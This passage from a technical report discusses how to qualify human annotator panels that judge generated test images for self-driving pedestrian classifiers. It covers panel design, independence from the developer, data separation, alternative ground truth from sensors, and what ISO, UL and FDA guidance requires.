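Annotators also have to check that the image shows the intended condition. A generator that should add heavy rain may produce a light drizzle, and the image would then appear in the wrong row of the coverage table even if the pedestrian is clear. The question designed earlier for the pedestrian images doesn't cover the weather, so the tester would need to add one that does.

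Some images test conditions that rarely occur. Riccio and Tonella point out that a real camera is unlikely to produce the pixel changes made by tools such as DLFuzz unless it malfunctions. They consider these tools more relevant to security, where an attacker might make such changes on purpose. People can recognise the "5" in almost all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, so a panel would rightly accept them as valid, but results on them are weak evidence of performance in bad weather.

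### Conditions for trusting a panel

The panel's question has to match the claim. One can check this by looking for an image on which the panel could answer correctly while the claim is false. "Is this a recognisable street scene?" fails this check because annotators could truthfully say yes to a street from which the pedestrian has vanished. "What do you see?" passes for the claim that the classifier missed a pedestrian, but not for the claim that any driver would have noticed the person at a glance, because the annotators had unlimited time.

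The annotators have to show separately for each condition in the safety case that they can judge the difficult images. A panel that recognises 97% of pedestrians overall may recognise only 80% at night. If the night images contain most of the failures, the overall figure is misleading.

Independence from the developer matters because every image that the panel dismisses can improve the result. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the images for the final check. The FDA keeps the doctors who establish the correct answers out of the study that measures how well doctors perform with the device. Hiding the classifier's output offers further protection. If failures and passes are shuffled together, even an annotator who wants to help the developer can't tell which images to dismiss.

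The developer's access to the test images also needs limits. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes the usual development cycle, in which engineers send images that the system got wrong for relabelling and then retrain on them. This is a sensible use of accepted failures, but an image used to train the classifier can no longer test it. Near-copies cause the same problem, so if a generator makes five versions of one street, all five should go either to training or to testing.

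The FDA discourages reusing test data after a developer has retrained the software. Developers who still reuse it should withhold the images from the engineers, log every access and set a small fixed limit on how often they use each case. A tester of generated images has less reason to reuse them, because the generator can produce new images and a panel can judge 200 of them in a morning.

A safety case also needs proof that the tester finalized the aggregation rule before anyone saw the votes. A dated protocol stored with someone outside the project is enough. The FDA likewise recommends that developers describe and finalize their scoring process before the evaluation begins.

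Keeping every annotator's answer to every image lets an outsider redo the analysis without a suspect annotator or repeat the correction for panel error. It takes almost no extra work, and it is the only condition that lets someone check the others later.

The most direct way to test a panel's verdict is to put the same question to a second panel. Engstrom and colleagues got a confirmation rate of 85% on a question for which an earlier team had found 71%, so a single panel's result may depend heavily on how the tester recruited and treated its members. The second panel should come from another source, and somebody else should train it from the written codebook. The FDA similarly warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent everyone who will use a device.

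How closely the panels must agree depends on the claim. If annotators in the running example are equally good and err independently, a second panel would reach a different majority verdict on about 16 of the 200 images, but its total would usually be within about eight of the first panel's 170. The share of genuine failures can therefore be reproducible even when many individual verdicts aren't. A claim about one image, however, requires both panels to agree on that image.

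A second panel can't reveal a mistake that both panels share, such as one that comes from the codebook.

### When people are the wrong standard

Many vehicles have sensors that detect things people can't see. Abbaspour and colleagues list lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses by day or night, and radar, whose signals can pass through other cars. Suppose a system with these sensors fails to detect a pedestrian standing in complete darkness. Annotators who see only the camera image will answer that the street is empty, so the panel will dismiss a real failure.

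In such cases the best standard is a record of what was in the scene. A simulator has this record because it places the pedestrian before rendering the image. For real recordings, another sensor such as lidar can help, but lidar performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and its measurements are too sparse to detect small objects reliably.

Medicine offers a precedent for using evidence other than human judgement of an image. The FDA lists several ways to establish a patient's true condition, including a doctor's interpretation, a biopsy, another device and a later scan.

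These alternatives also help with images that mislead every annotator. If all three annotators take a foggy lamppost for a person, the original photograph, without the generated fog, will reveal the mistake. If the image comes from a video, neighbouring frames may help. If a generative model produced the picture from scratch, there may be nothing to consult, and the tester can then only report that verdicts on foggy images are uncertain.

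Even where people see well, matching them may be too low a standard. Hu and colleagues require that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions not affect the system's either. This is a reasonable minimum for a system that replaces a human driver, but it doesn't require the system to find a pedestrian whom most people would miss, even if the camera recorded enough detail for software to do so.

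Comparing only eyesight also leaves out what drivers do when they can't see well. In Hawkins's example, the developer has to show that the software is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. A competent driver also slows down in fog, so a car whose software spots stop signs equally well but keeps its speed would be more dangerous.

This affects how a tester should treat the answer "I cannot tell whether anyone is in it". Under the rules used so far, an image that gets this answer from most of the panel doesn't count as a genuine failure, because the panel hasn't confirmed that it shows a pedestrian. But a driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a person should brake, so a classifier that confidently answers "no pedestrian" has made a dangerous mistake even if the shape turns out not to be a person.

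The tester can handle this by using a third label, "uncertain", as the correct answer for some images. A classifier would pass such an image by reporting low confidence and fail it by ruling out a pedestrian with high confidence. The system that Hawkins describes can similarly reject pictures that are too dark or noisy before they reach the sign detector, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

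Caution also has drawbacks. Hawkins notes that a vehicle that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, and a car that brakes for every shadow would be useless. The third answer is therefore suitable only for images that could plausibly come from a real camera. If a generator produces a smear that no camera would record, the classifier's answer doesn't matter.

### What official guidance requires

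International standards for cars leave most of these choices to the developer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a vehicle's sensors or software are not good enough for the situation, such as when a classifier misses pedestrians at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that standard to AI.

The introduction to a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 explains that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptable level of risk. Developers have to build an argument for each project instead. The draft's example argument includes "assurance claim points", where the developer justifies confidence in a piece of evidence. These points would be a natural place to show that a panel is qualified.

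The ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists make some form of human check hard to avoid. Each test case needs pass and fail criteria, and the test cases together must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified range of inputs. Generated images can't meet either requirement until somebody has established what they show. But Hawkins lists no required number of annotators, aggregation rule or acceptable error rate.

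Hawkins's own example comes closest to the subject. The photographs in it contain too little heavy rain, so the developers add rain and glare with generative AI, then check a random sample of the results for relevance and accuracy. Hawkins doesn't specify how large the sample is, how many people check it or what share of bad images would be too high.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and sets out the topics the case must address. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks, so the developer again has to design the panel and defend the design.

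The FDA gives more detail than any of these about the people who supply the correct answers. It recommends that developers report how many there were, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, the information they could see and the criteria they applied. Developers should also explain how they combined the answers into one verdict and handled disagreements. This is a good template for reporting on a panel that judges generated images, although the guidance is not binding and concerns scans of patients. The guidance sets no minimum number of experts and no required level of agreement.

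Draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025 would extend part of this to what users are told. The labelling of a medical device that uses AI should describe the criteria and expertise behind the correct answers, for both the development data and the data used to measure performance. As of April 2026, the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

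Manufacturers check human inspectors with a procedure called attribute agreement analysis. Several inspectors judge the same set of good and defective parts, usually two or three times each and in a different order every time. The analysis compares each inspector's answers with their own earlier answers, the other inspectors' answers and the known condition of the parts. A tester could use the same design with gold images.

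The factory method assumes that someone can determine each part's true condition, for instance with a gauge. For a photograph with added fog, the original picture can serve as the reference. For an image that a model generates from scratch, the only reference is the answers of careful people, and none of the guidance described here explains how to qualify a panel in that case.
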